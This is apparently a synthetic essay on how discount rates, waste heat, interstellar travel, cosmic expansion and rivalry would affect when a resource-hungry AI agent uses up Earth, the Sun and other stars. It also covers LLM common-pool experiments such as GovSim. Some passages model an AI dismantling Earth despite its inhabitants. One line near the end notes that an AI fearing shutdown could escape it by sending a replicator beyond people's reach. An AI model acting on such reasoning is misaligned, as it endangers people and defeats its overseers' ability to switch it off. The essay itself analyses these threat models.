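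But the schedule is probably too fast. The calculation treats energy as the only bottleneck and leaves out the growth of the mines and factories. Heat is a more fundamental problem. Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling the planet's core as a worry, but the work itself would also produce enormous heat. If only a tenth of the lifting energy turned into heat on Mercury, the surface would have to be at about 4,000°C, hot enough to boil iron, to radiate that heat away over the last four years. Keeping the surface at 1,000 kelvin (about 730°C) would stretch the job to more than a thousand years. An agent could avoid some of this by launching the material hot or by building radiators much larger than the planet, but either would take more equipment than the calculation allows for.

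If the finished swarm put a thirtieth of the Sun's output into lifting, as in the Mercury calculation, it would take about seven months to collect the energy needed to take the Earth apart. Heat would again limit the pace. If a tenth of the lifting energy became heat, and the Earth's surface stayed at 1,000 kelvin, dismantling it would take roughly 25,000 years. An agent that discounts at 1% a year would therefore get almost nothing from the deeper layers unless it found a better way to cool them. The surface would still be lethal to people from the start.

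### Waste heat on the Earth

Heat would also limit an industry that stayed on the Earth without dismantling it. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. People currently use about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year and the energy came from sources such as nuclear power, waste heat would reach a tenth of the absorbed sunlight after about nine years, warming the surface by roughly 7°C. After about 13 years it would equal the absorbed sunlight, warming the surface by roughly 55°C.

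Curtis and Lugauer (2025) built an economic model in which waste heat reduces output and growth, but heat-saving technology can offset the damage. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, by Abbot and Malani, combines simple economic and physical models to study the same limit. Waste heat could harm an AI much less than it harms people, because machines don't need crops and many can run at temperatures that would kill us. An agent that didn't care about people might therefore keep running its factories even if their heat made the Earth uninhabitable.

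Solar panels on the ground add less heat, since the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but the supply is limited. The research organisation Forethought estimates in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that solar power on the Earth could increase the energy the economy captures about 3,000-fold, and that solar power in space could increase it a further billionfold. If energy capture doubled every year, industry would reach the limit on the ground in under 12 years and the limit in space 30 years after that. A fast-growing agent therefore has reason to expand into space within a couple of decades, even if it is quite impatient. It also has reason to use the Earth heavily before then, because its factories start here.

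### Why leaving later can mean arriving sooner

An agent that wants to reach other stars must decide when to leave. A ship launched today might take thousands of years, and a faster one launched a century later could overtake it. In 2006, Andrew Kennedy called this problem the "wait calculation".

Suppose a trip would take t₀ years with today's ships, and that the top speed of new ships rises at a steady yearly rate r. An agent that waits s years before leaving will arrive after

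s + t₀ × e^(−rs)

years. This total is lowest if the agent leaves when the trip has become short enough to take 1/r years. Before then, another year of waiting cuts more than a year off the journey. After then, it cuts less.

At the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, about 17 km a second, a trip to the nearest star after the Sun would take roughly 75,000 years. If speeds rise by 1.4% a year, a ship would arrive earliest by waiting about 500 years to leave, when the trip would take about 71 years. It would arrive some 570 years from now, tens of thousands of years before a ship launched today at Voyager 1's speed.

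Suppose the agent's energy supply doubles every year. A ship's energy rises with the square of its speed, at least at speeds well below that of light, so speeds can grow at a continuous rate of about 35% a year. The formula gives a best travel time of 2.9 years, but light takes 4.25 years to make the trip. The agent should therefore keep building at home until its ships can get close to the speed of light, which would take about 28 years.

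Armstrong and Sandberg's figures show how much an agent gains by building up first. In one of their designs, a fixed launcher accelerates a 15-tonne probe to 80% of the speed of light, and a fusion rocket later slows it down. The 1 km² array on Mercury would need about 19,000 years to supply the energy for one launch, while the finished swarm could power about 70,000 launches every second.

If an agent cares only about what it will gain on arrival, the best departure date is the one that gets it there soonest, at any positive discount rate. Patience affects whether the voyage is worth making, but an agent that wants to go should usually spend a few decades first turning nearby matter into power plants and launchers. Once it can travel at close to the speed of light, it no longer has a reason to wait, and further delay puts some distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

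### Saving matter for a colder universe

The agent eventually runs out of matter it can reach, so it stops adding machines. It then has to decide when to use what it has. An agent that wants paperclips can make them right away, but one that wants as much computation as possible may have a reason to wait for a very long time.

Erasing one bit of information produces at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. This minimum is called Landauer's limit. At half the temperature, the same energy can erase twice as many bits. The faint radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin, and it cools as the universe expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that an advanced civilisation might therefore gather resources early and then aestivate, or sleep through the hot period. They offer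 this as an explanation of why we see no aliens.

Sandberg and colleagues claim that waiting for the universe to cool would let an agent do 10^30 times more computation with the same resources. The temperature can't fall forever, because the accelerating expansion of space produces a tiny amount of radiation, at about 3 × 10^−30 kelvin. The background should reach that floor in about 1.4 trillion years. They calculate that the mass of the Earth alone, fully converted into energy at that point, could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today. Waiting any longer would gain the agent nothing, so it would have no reason to keep putting off using its resources.

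Computers can avoid Landauer's limit for many operations by making them reversible, so that they erase nothing. Sandberg and colleagues argue that even the best computer would still have to erase some bits to correct errors and clear memory. They also find that an agent with a fixed supply of energy should use it slowly, because a computer stays cooler when it works slowly. With 10,000 times as long to finish, the agent could erase about ten times as many bits.

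By the detour rule from earlier, waiting for the universe to cool is worthwhile only if the agent's discount rate δ is below ln(m)/T, where m is the gain and T is the wait. With m at 10^30 and T at 1.4 trillion years, the limit is about 5 × 10^−11 a year, or 1 part in 20 billion, which is also the effective annual return on waiting. An agent that discounts at 0.001% a year could be patient enough to cross the galaxy, but its discount rate would still be about 200,000 times too high for it to aestivate.

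Sandberg and colleagues give several reasons to expect very low discount rates. A mature civilisation would have removed most dangers to itself, and only patient civilisations would undertake projects on this scale. An agent that discounts by the time it experiences could also sleep through the wait without discounting for it. Sleep wouldn't protect the agent from being destroyed, however, and a yearly risk of destruction of even one in a billion would make survival to the end of the wait practically impossible.

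In 2019, Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel published a reply that undermines the claimed gain from waiting. Erasing a bit means moving disorder out of the computer and into something else. The present universe is full of systems far from their most disordered state, and a computer can transfer its disorder to them at a rate of one bit for each bit erased. A colder background does not improve this rate. Sandberg and colleagues assume instead that the disorder has to go into the background radiation, which would be a poor place to put it today because the background is still warm.

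Suppose an agent has a large block of memory with every bit set to zero. It can push a billion unwanted bits into the memory now or in a trillion years, and will use up the same amount of memory either way. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel conclude that aliens would not have to wait before becoming active. Their argument seems right, and it means the factor of 10^30 is not a good reason to expect a patient AI to stay idle. It also doesn't give an agent with a discount rate of zero a reason to hurry. Such an agent may not mind when it uses its stores, provided they don't decay.

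Sandberg and colleagues expect a sleeping agent to leave machines behind to guard its territory. The machines would stop invaders and younger civilisations from doing anything that lowered the territory's value, such as, perhaps, launching self-copying probes. People could then live for a very long time on an Earth that another agent had taken but not used.

### Does burning count as waiting?

Waiting saves a resource only if the resource doesn't run down on its own. Coal left in the ground remains available, but the Sun turns hydrogen into light that mostly escapes into space. Some people conclude that a patient agent should dismantle the Sun as soon as it can. They consider this the cautious choice because an agent can always rebuild machines into other machines but can never recover lost starlight.

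However, the Sun wastes its energy very slowly. If an agent could fuse all the Sun's hydrogen, it would lose about 1 part in 70 billion of the total energy each year to escaping sunlight, or about 1 part in 7 million over 10,000 years. If it could convert matter entirely into energy, the fraction lost would be even smaller. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a star like the Sun loses less than 0.1% of its mass by shining over its whole life, and conclude that a waiting civilisation needn't stop its stars from burning. An agent that did want to avoid the loss could surround the Sun with collectors and leave the star intact, although this could still leave the Earth in the dark.

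Dismantling the Sun would also be a far larger job than dismantling a planet. Pulling it apart against its own gravity would take as much energy as it now emits in roughly 20 million years, although the heat already inside it could supply about half of that. Fusion reactors could speed up the work, because fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift about 3,000 kg off the Sun. An agent might still want the Sun's matter soon so that it can grow by building more computers, but the loss of starlight adds little to that reason.

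### When an agent can't undo its choice

Another reason for a patient agent to leave something alone is that it might later learn the thing was valuable. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness, where development can't be undone but can be postponed. They showed that people who expect to learn more should require a larger expected benefit before choosing the permanent option than they otherwise would, even if they don't mind risk. The extra value of waiting is now usually called option value or quasi-option value.

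Suppose the Earth's matter is worth 100 to an agent, and there is a 5% chance that an intact Earth is worth 1,000 to it, perhaps because living things contain information that it can't get elsewhere, and otherwise nothing. Keeping the planet forever has an expected value of only 50, so an agent that had to make a final choice now would dismantle it. But if waiting one year would reveal the answer, the agent could keep the planet in the 5% case and dismantle it otherwise. Waiting would then have an expected value of 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 100, or 145.

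An agent that discounts at 10% a year values waiting at 131 today, so it waits. But if it could invest the Earth's matter in machines that double every year, starting now would give it 200 by the end of the year, and it would dismantle the planet at any discount rate. In this example, the agent waits only if its growth rate and its discount rate are both below 37% a year. Patience alone doesn't make the option worth keeping, because a fast-growing agent loses a lot by waiting even if it doesn't discount at all.

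That calculation assumes that a shortage of matter limits the agent's growth, which would seldom be true early on. An agent with a million tonnes of machines needs only another million tonnes of matter for its next doubling, and it could get that from a small asteroid or a few mines. At that stage, it lacks machines. It would then lose very little by leaving most of the Earth untouched, and a small option value might be enough to make it do so. It would lose more later, when it had used up the other easy sources and needed a planet's worth of matter for its next doubling.

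Option value also gives the agent a reason to preserve only what it couldn't recreate. An agent that wanted the information in living things might scan or collect samples of every species and then dismantle the planet anyway.

Whether patience protects a resource depends largely on whether the agent is still growing. During growth, patience is if anything a reason to convert more matter sooner, so that the agent has more to use at the end. Building a machine doesn't use up its iron, because the agent can melt the machine down and use the iron for something else a million years later. But the people who lived on top of that iron have still lost it, even if the agent is saving it for later.

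After growth ends, a patient agent may leave the remaining matter alone for a long time. If the delay is long enough, this could be as good as protection for anyone still living on it. An agent that waited only 50 years for better mining machines would still cut human life on Earth short, but one that waited a trillion years would not, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter and will probably make the planet uninhabitable in about a billion years.

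## How much lies beyond the solar system at a given speed and discount rate

An agent that can reach other stars could gain far more from them than from the solar system if it is willing to wait. Their value to it depends on how fast its probes travel and how steeply it discounts for the travel time.

### How many galaxies a probe could reach

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far probes could get if they set out now, coasted, and used a rocket to stop. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can copy itself using local material. The energy figures are for launching probes at every galaxy in reach, and the last column shows how long a swarm of solar collectors built from Mercury would take to supply that energy.

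| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Farthest reach | Galaxies in reach | Launch energy | Time to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million | 1.1 × 10^29 joules | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million | 1.4 × 10^30 joules | 6 hours |
| 99% | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.13 billion | 5.3 × 10^29 joules | 2.3 hours |

The fastest probes need less energy than the 80% ones because they brake with antimatter. Antimatter holds so much more energy per kilogram than fusion fuel that each probe weighs 5 kg at launch instead of 15 tonnes. The total assumes that making antimatter takes no more energy than the antimatter contains, which is very optimistic.

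Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the most vulnerable. The fuel needed for braking rises steeply as a rocket gets less efficient. If the fusion rocket were half as efficient as they assume, a probe travelling at 80% of the speed of light would weigh about 3,000 tonnes, and powering all the launches would take about 50 days instead of six hours.

At 99% of light speed, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade, so Armstrong and Sandberg send 40 of these probes to each galaxy. They warn that with ten times as much dust, it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies that gravity binds to the Milky Way. But their own formula suggests that 40 probes each would still be enough for the roughly five million galaxies within about 1.4 billion light-years, while galaxies at the edge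 of the range would need hundreds of trillions each.

The size of the replicator seems at least as uncertain. Armstrong and Sandberg assume 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighing a gram can grow into an oak. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a cautious 1980 design by Robert Freitas. At that weight, the 80% launches would use the swarm's whole output for 11,400 years. A single probe would take only about four minutes of that output, so an agent with a swarm could easily send some.

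Speeds may have to be lower inside a galaxy, where gas and dust are denser. Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) cites a 2017 analysis suggesting that the tiny probes Breakthrough Starshot plans to send to nearby stars could travel at about 20% of light speed with modest shielding. Tarsney expects that larger probes could go nearly as fast if they were narrow, but uses 10% as a fairly cautious figure. Starshot's probes would fly past their targets, which is much easier than stopping there, as settlers would have to.

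A 1981 estimate was that relatively slow ships could settle the Milky Way's disc in 50 million to one billion years. Armstrong and Sandberg expect settlement to be much faster, with each settled system sending probes directly to a huge number of others. Probes would then reach nearly every star in at most two or three generations of replicators, and travel would take up most of the time. At 10% of light speed, the trip to the far edge of the disc would take about 1.3 million years.

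### Why the reachable universe shrinks

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Gravity holds each group of galaxies together, but the distances between groups keep growing, and in the long run they will double about every 12 billion years. Light that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is already far enough away.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that limit at 16.5 billion light-years, a radius that contains about 20 billion galaxies. Each year of delay shortens the radius by about one light-year, measured in today's distances, and puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach. The yearly loss is roughly one five-billionth of the reachable volume, so the loss rate ℓ is about 2 × 10^−10 a year. By Ord's figures, waiting a million years loses about 0.02% of the galaxies, and waiting a billion years loses about 20%. After 150 billion years,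 only the Local Group is still reachable. The percentages are much the same for any travel speed between 2% and 100% of light speed.

The number of galaxies within reach, however, depends heavily on speed. A probe that keeps a constant speed reaches a distance proportional to that speed, so at 10% of light speed it can reach only a thousandth of the volume that light can. To keep a constant speed, it has to speed up again along the way, because the expansion of space slows anything that coasts. Armstrong and Sandberg's 50% probes coast, so they get only half as far as Ord's would. Below about 0.2% of light speed, a probe from Earth can't escape the Milky Way's gravity.

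An agent that needs its results sent home can use much less. Even at light speed, a probe that travels beyond half the reachable radius can never return or send a signal home. A sphere of half that radius contains an eighth of the volume, or around 2 billion galaxies.

These limits assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Ord notes that if the acceleration were an illusion, there would be no finite limit on how far an agent could reach and no such penalty for delay. If dark energy grew stronger, the expansion could eventually tear everything apart, so even a patient agent would have a deadline.

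The loss rate matters only to extremely patient agents. A discount rate of 0.1% a year is about five million times larger than ℓ, and it would make other galaxies nearly worthless long before they became unreachable. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light-years away, so reaching it at half the speed of light would take 5 million years. Even at a discount rate of 0.001% a year, its stars, if there are a trillion of them, would together be worth about 2 ten-billionths of what the Sun is worth today. The billions of reachable galaxies would therefore have little effect on what most agents do.

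### When the stars outweigh the solar system

Most agents would care much more about the stars near the Sun. Suppose every star yields as much value each year as the solar system, starting as soon as a probe arrives. At speed v, a star d light-years away starts to pay off d/v years after launch. To an agent with discount rate δ, it is worth

e^(−δd/v)

times as much as the solar system. If there are ρ stars per cubic light-year, a thin shell at distance d holds 4πρd² stars for each light-year of its thickness. Adding up the value of all the shells gives

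value of the other stars ÷ value of the solar system = 8πρv³/δ³.

The result is the same if the agent uses up each star's matter once, on arrival, instead of drawing a yearly income from it.

Near the Sun, ρ is about 0.004, so the other stars are worth as much as the solar system when δ is about 0.47v a year. This break-even rate is 23% a year at half the speed of light, 4.7% at a tenth and 0.5% at a hundredth. The table shows how many solar systems the other stars are worth at other rates.

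| Discount rate | 50% of light speed | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | 37 | 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| 1% a year | 13,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% a year | 13 million | 100,000 | 100 |

Only the ratio of probe speed to discount rate, v/δ, enters the formula, so either doubling the speed or halving the discount rate raises the value of the stars eightfold. Much of what looks like patient behaviour could therefore come from fast probes.

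Among other simplifications, the calculation spreads stars evenly through space, which puts fractions of stars closer than any real one. Using the actual positions of the nearest stars would lower the break-even rates by only about a tenth, but the smallest values in the table are much too high. At 1% of light speed, the closest star is 425 years away, and an agent that discounts at 7% would value it at about 1 part in 10^13 of the solar system.

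The density also varies over long distances. At half the speed of light and a discount rate of 0.1%, the stars that contribute most are about 1,000 light-years away, but the Milky Way's disc extends only about 500 light-years above and below the Sun. The figure of 13 million is therefore too high, perhaps by a factor of two. Most stars are also much dimmer than the Sun, which lowers their value to an agent that wants energy.

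The time needed to build up industry after arrival is a more serious omission for a fast, impatient agent. If each new system took 31 years to develop, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule for Mercury, the break-even rate at half light speed would fall from 23% to about 9%. At a hundredth of light speed, the rate would hardly change, because the voyages already take centuries.

The break-even rate is lower if the agent needs its results at home. Shipping matter back at the same speed doubles every delay and halves the break-even rate, to 12% at half light speed. If the agent wants only information, such as mathematical proofs, it can send that home at the speed of light, and the rate is about 15%.

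An agent above the break-even rate may still send probes, because a launch uses so few resources. The break-even formula measures how much of what the agent wants lies elsewhere, not whether it will go. Suppose an agent that already has a full swarm uses Armstrong and Sandberg's 80%-of-light-speed design, sends two probes for safety, and needs 31 years to build at the other end. A trip to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, would be worthwhile at any discount rate up to about 75% a year, or about 34% with the 500-tonne replicator.

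### Does exponential discounting make expansion worthless?

In the LessWrong post *Rationalists don't care about the future*, PhilGoetz (2011) argued that an agent with ordinary exponential discounting need not even consider expanding beyond its planet. Like the objection that Bostrom answered in a footnote, the argument rests on the point that exponential discounting eventually outpaces growth limited by the speed of light.

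In the post's model, a civilisation spreads at light speed from the centre of a disc-shaped galaxy and holds about 120t² stars after t years. It discounts at the rate of return on investment. PhilGoetz assumes that invested money doubles every ten years, so value halves with every ten years of delay, a discount rate of 6.9% a year.

The post concludes that everything after the first ten years makes up only 3.3% of the total. This has the shares the wrong way round. With a = 0.0693, the share of the total that arrives in the first T years is

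1 − e^(−aT) × (1 + aT + (aT)²/2).

For T = 10, this comes to 3.3%, so about 97% of the value arrives later. A commenter pointed this out after checking the sum with several programs, but PhilGoetz kept the original figures. Half of the value arrives after year 39, and 99% arrives by year 121, so the agent would care a great deal about the next century but little about the rest of the millennium.

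That is long enough for expansion to be worthwhile. By the break-even formula, a civilisation starting from the Sun at light speed with this discount rate would value the other stars at about 300 solar systems. At half light speed they would be worth 38, and at a tenth of light speed only 0.3. PhilGoetz is right that exponential discounting eventually outpaces the growth in reachable resources, but this only makes the total value finite, and a finite total can be large or small.

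The post is correct about its other case, in which minds run 100 times faster and discount by the time they experience, so that value halves about every five weeks. All but about 2 parts in 10^27 of the total value then arrives in the first ten years. Even if the agent expanded at light speed, the nearest star would be worth about 2 parts in 10^13 of the Sun's value. This applies only to an agent that discounts by the time it experiences.

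Several comments on *Rationalists don't care about the future* question the discount rate. One commenter argued that investors with no time preference would also insist on a good return, so this kind of discounting lasts only as long as the investment opportunities do. Another added that if the speed of light prevents exponential growth from lasting forever, it also prevents interest rates from staying at today's level forever. I think this is the best reply, because the model assumes that growth slows to a power of time but keeps a discount rate from an exponentially growing economy.

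Other commenters rejected exponential discounting. PhilGoetz answered that any other kind makes an agent's preferences inconsistent over time. That is true if the discount depends only on the delay before a reward, but an agent could instead attach fixed weights to calendar dates. Those weights need not follow an exponential curve, and they would never lead the agent to reverse its plans. A hyperbolic discounter does reverse its plans, but it would care a great deal about expansion. If its territory grows as t³ and its discount factor falls roughly as 1/t, each later year matters more to it than the last, until it runs out of stars to reach.

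One commenter suggested that people's indifference to distant galaxies might have nothing to do with time. This commenter didn't care whether happy people would fill a distant galaxy in five years or a billion. Their concern for such people was bounded, so a trillion more of them didn't matter a trillion times as much. An AI's preferences could be bounded too. If a million stars gave it nearly everything it wanted, it would have little reason to go further, even with a discount rate of zero.

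PhilGoetz also thought that an AI that cared about the distant future might kill most people on Earth if they threatened its plans during a risky transition, while an AI indifferent to the future would have no such motive. But an impatient AI could still want any matter it could use within the decade, including the matter people depend on.

### A constant chance of being cut short

Tarsney's model assumes the same kind of growth but discounts for a constant yearly chance r that something cancels the long-run effect of a choice made today. It includes no time preference.

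Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One pays for public health programmes, which yield about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other goes towards reducing the risk that humanity dies out in the next thousand years. Tarsney assumes very cautiously that this lowers the risk by only 2 parts in 100 trillion. The expected value of that reduction is

p × ∫ (E + S × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt.

Here p is the reduction in risk, E is the value a surviving civilisation produces on Earth each year, S is the value it produces each year at every other star, and n(t) is the number of stars it has settled by time t. Settlement begins in a thousand years and spreads at 10% of light speed, and each star supports 300 million people on average. The factor e^(−rt) is the chance that nothing has cancelled the effect by time t. A catastrophe that destroys the civilisation could cancel it, as could the rise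 of a new civilisation that would have replaced an extinct humanity.

The table gives the results, counting the public health programmes as 1.

| Yearly chance of cancellation (r) | Value of reducing the risk | Time by which 99% of it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | 540 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 100,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 1 million years |
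| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 5.6 million years |

The two options are equal when r is about 1 in 7,400 a year. If people never leave the solar system, the options are equal only when r is about 1 in 80 million, so nearly all the value in the table's lower rows comes from settling other stars. Cutting r from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies the value by 10,000, because the civilisation lasts ten times as long on average and has a thousand times as many stars. The increase is smaller once r is low enough for the civilisation to fill the Milky Way.

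The calculation also applies to an AI that wants resources and discounts only because something might destroy it. With r in place of δ, the part of Tarsney's formula that covers the stars has the same form as the break-even formula. The numbers differ because Tarsney averages the Milky Way's stars over a sphere that is mostly empty space and values each star at only a twentieth of the Earth. At 10% of light speed, the stars then outweigh the Earth only if r is below 0.3% a year, compared with 4.7% in the break-even formula. Tarsney chose low values to test whether the case for the far future would still hold. For an agent deciding whether to send its first probes, the density of stars near the Sun seems a better guide than Tarsney's average.

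An agent would rarely know its r exactly, and this uncertainty greatly raises the expected value of resources beyond the solar system. Tarsney assigns a one in a thousand chance to large-scale settlement and, if it happens, a one in a thousand chance that r is as low as 1 in a million. These chances alone make reducing the risk worth 47 times as much as the health programmes. An agent that maximises expected value would therefore act largely on the possibility that it is safer than it thinks. Tarsney is uneasy about basing choices on such tiny probabilities, and an AI might be built to ignore them.

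The constant r is probably the model's most questionable assumption, because spreading out could make an agent safer. An asteroid or a nearby exploding star might destroy one settlement but not a hundred. Suppose an agent faces a 1% chance of destruction this year, and that this chance halves every century as its settlements multiply. The yearly risks then add up to a finite amount, which leaves the agent about a 24% chance of surviving forever. It would therefore treat even the most distant future as worth about a quarter of its full value. If the risk stayed at 1% a year, the agent would have almost no chance of lasting even 10,000 years.

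Tarsney doubts that settlement would protect a civilisation this well, because engineered diseases, wars and hostile AI could spread from one star to the next. New technologies may also bring new dangers. Ord is somewhat more optimistic about scattered settlements but worries that their values could drift until they no longer pursued the original aims. An AI would face a similar problem if it copied a flaw in its goals into every probe.

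In the long run, therefore, only the part of the risk that can reach every settlement matters. If 0.9 percentage points of a 1% yearly risk are local and 0.1 points are shared, the agent's effective discount rate falls towards 0.1% as it spreads. At 10% of light speed, this would raise the value of the other stars from about 100 solar systems to as much as 100,000. Expansion also means that the agent's goals can survive the loss of the solar system. An AI that feared people might switch it off could remove much of that risk by getting a single working replicator out of their reach.

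Spreading out does not reduce pure time preference, so an agent that is impatient for that reason would still place almost no value on distant stars.

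## How rivals and insecure possession change the timing

An agent that leaves the Earth alone for a thousand years can come back for it only if nobody else takes it first. Another AI or a human government might take it within years, and aliens might in the very distant future. Even an agent with a discount rate of zero can therefore have a reason to hurry. How strong that reason is depends on who the rivals are and whether the agent can secure a resource without using it.

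### When an owner might lose the deposit

Suppose the owner of an oil field can earn 3% a year on other investments and faces a 7% yearly risk that a government will seize the field without compensation. A steady risk of loss adds to the interest rate, so the owner discounts future oil at 10% a year instead of 3%. If buyers spend the same total on oil every year, Hotelling's rule implies that owners sell half their oil in 7 years instead of 23.

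*Ownership Risk and the Use of Common-Pool Natural Resources* credits a 1975 paper by Long with the view that owners overuse their resources when their ownership is insecure. The evidence is mixed. Deacon and Bohn (2000), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, found that countries with less secure ownership cut down their forests faster but extract their oil more slowly. They measured security with an index built from estimates of how a country's type of government and its political violence affect investment.

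The likely reason is that felling trees takes little equipment, while an oil company has to pay for exploration and wells years before it gets its money back. In the model where a machine takes five years to produce as much as went into building it, an owner never opens a deposit if the total discount rate is 20% or more, as it is with a 5% interest rate and a 15% risk of seizure. Once the wells exist, the same risk is a reason to pump as fast as possible. This explanation fits both resources, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because unstable countries differ from stable ones in many other ways.

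An AI with fast-growing industry would be more like the logger. If its machines could replace the resources used to build them within months, it would still invest unless it expected to lose the site in about that time. Any smaller risk of losing the site would make it hurry.

Whether the agent would also use the material quickly depends on what rivals could seize. If ore is at risk only while it is in the ground, a patient agent should dig it up and store it somewhere safe. If rivals could seize the stores just as easily, the agent should use the ore. If the agent can guard the deposit, it may not need to dig at all. An agent that plans to leave a planet untouched for 1,000 years, with a 0.1% risk of losing it each year, has a 63% chance of losing it over that period. With a discount rate of zero, the agent would give up as much as 63% of the planet's value to remove the risk.

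An agent that guarded the Earth against rivals would not necessarily leave people in charge of it, since people may be the rivals. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) assumes that nobody can profitably seize territory from an advanced civilisation, because the defenders could destroy the resources rather than hand them over. That would deter an invader who only wanted the resources, but an owner willing to destroy a planet would protect its inhabitants poorly.

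### The fish war

Sometimes no one owns the resource, and several users draw on it. In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) analysed two countries that fish the same waters, each taking account of what the other does. If fishing leaves a fraction x of the largest stock the waters can support, the next period starts with a fraction x^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Each country's benefit from a catch c is ln c, so extra fish are worth less as the catch grows. Each country discounts later benefits by a factor β per period.

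Write a for the product αβ. If the countries cooperate, they should catch a share 1 − a of the stock each period. If each chooses its own best catch instead, then leaving a fish in the water is less attractive, because the other country will catch some of whatever it leaves. Each country sets the benefit of one more fish now equal to its own future benefit from leaving it, ignoring the other country's loss. Together they catch

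2(1 − a)/(2 − a).

With n countries, the share is n(1 − a)/(n − (n − 1)a).

| Users of the stock | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 | a = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, or a group that cooperates | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Two rivals | 67% | 18% | 2% |
| Ten rivals | 91% | 53% | 9% |

Patience reduces the catch in every row but does not remove the overuse. Two very patient rivals take almost twice what they would if they cooperated, while two very impatient ones take about the same either way, because neither cares much about next year's fish.

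If α is 0.9 and the countries barely discount the future, a is about 0.9. Cooperation then keeps the stock at 39% of its natural maximum, while rivalry lowers it to 16%. The rivals take a larger share of a much smaller stock, so they catch 23% less fish each year than they would by cooperating. An observer who thought the stock had a single owner would infer a discount rate of about 9.5% per period. Competition is therefore another reason why rapid resource use is weak evidence of impatience.

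Rivalry can be worse over ore, which does not grow back. A sole owner would use up the remaining deposit at a yearly rate of δ/η, while two rivals together use it up at 2δ/(2η − 1). That is twice as fast at η = 1 and six times as fast at η = 0.6. At η = 0.5 or below, neither rival has any reason to hold back, so both extract as fast as their equipment allows. Storage removes this reason even at a higher η. The fish war model assumes that a country eats what it catches, but an AI could stockpile iron for a million years, so however patient it was, it would want to take as much as it could before its rival did.

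Patience can also help by making threats effective. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, studied a "cold fish war", in which each side's catch can depend on what the other has done before. Two countries might agree to take the cooperative share and return to the fish war for ever if either cheats. With α at 0.9, this threat prevents cheating at any discount factor above about 0.51 per period. Cave also considered whether such threats survive renegotiation, since after someone cheats, both sides would gain by forgiving and starting again.

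Two AIs might not be able to rely on the threat of retaliation, which works only if each side can see what the other takes and will still be able to retaliate afterwards. If one could seize most of the resource in a single move, or destroy its rival, there would be no later rounds in which to punish it.

### Language models that share a resource

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can avoid a fish war. In their simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model share a lake and fish it. The lake supports up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. The five copies can therefore each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. They choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took, and then talk. A run succeeds if the stock survives for 12 months. Two other versions replace the fish, one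 with pasture and the other with clean water.

The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7%. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never succeeded. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the success rate fell to 33.3%.

Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their catches. Prompting the models to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the stock last significantly longer. This suggests that the problem was poor planning rather than indifference to later months. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated key experiments and confirmed that larger models do better.

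In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave eight newer models a similar lake. Each group had five agents, and each agent needed seven fish a round to survive. In some runs, the agents could propose laws as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them. The table shows how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

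| Fish supply | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| More than enough for five | 52.5% | 75% |
| Just enough on average, but shrinking | 5% | 5% |
| Eventually too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row could be due to chance after correction for the number of comparisons. The effect of scarcity is much clearer. When there was too little for everyone, agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely voted for it. Starting the group with a shared reserve of 100 units raised success in the scarcest condition from 2.5% to 27.5% and almost ended the proposals to expel anyone.

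GovSim is harder when agents can't communicate. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a Qwen model play it without talking. When the copies tried to predict one another's catches, the resource lasted for 32% of the 12 months on average. In their explanation, an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. When the prompt instead led each copy to work out a fair division from the situation and its own label, the resource lasted for 85% of the time.

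*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to discounting. Four copies of a model draw on a shared energy reserve for 24 rounds, each consisting of a day and a night. The copies cannot communicate, and each is instructed to keep its own electricity supply going. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full. All three models tested preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than this maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, all three ran the reserve down, and on average it was less than half full by rounds five to seven.

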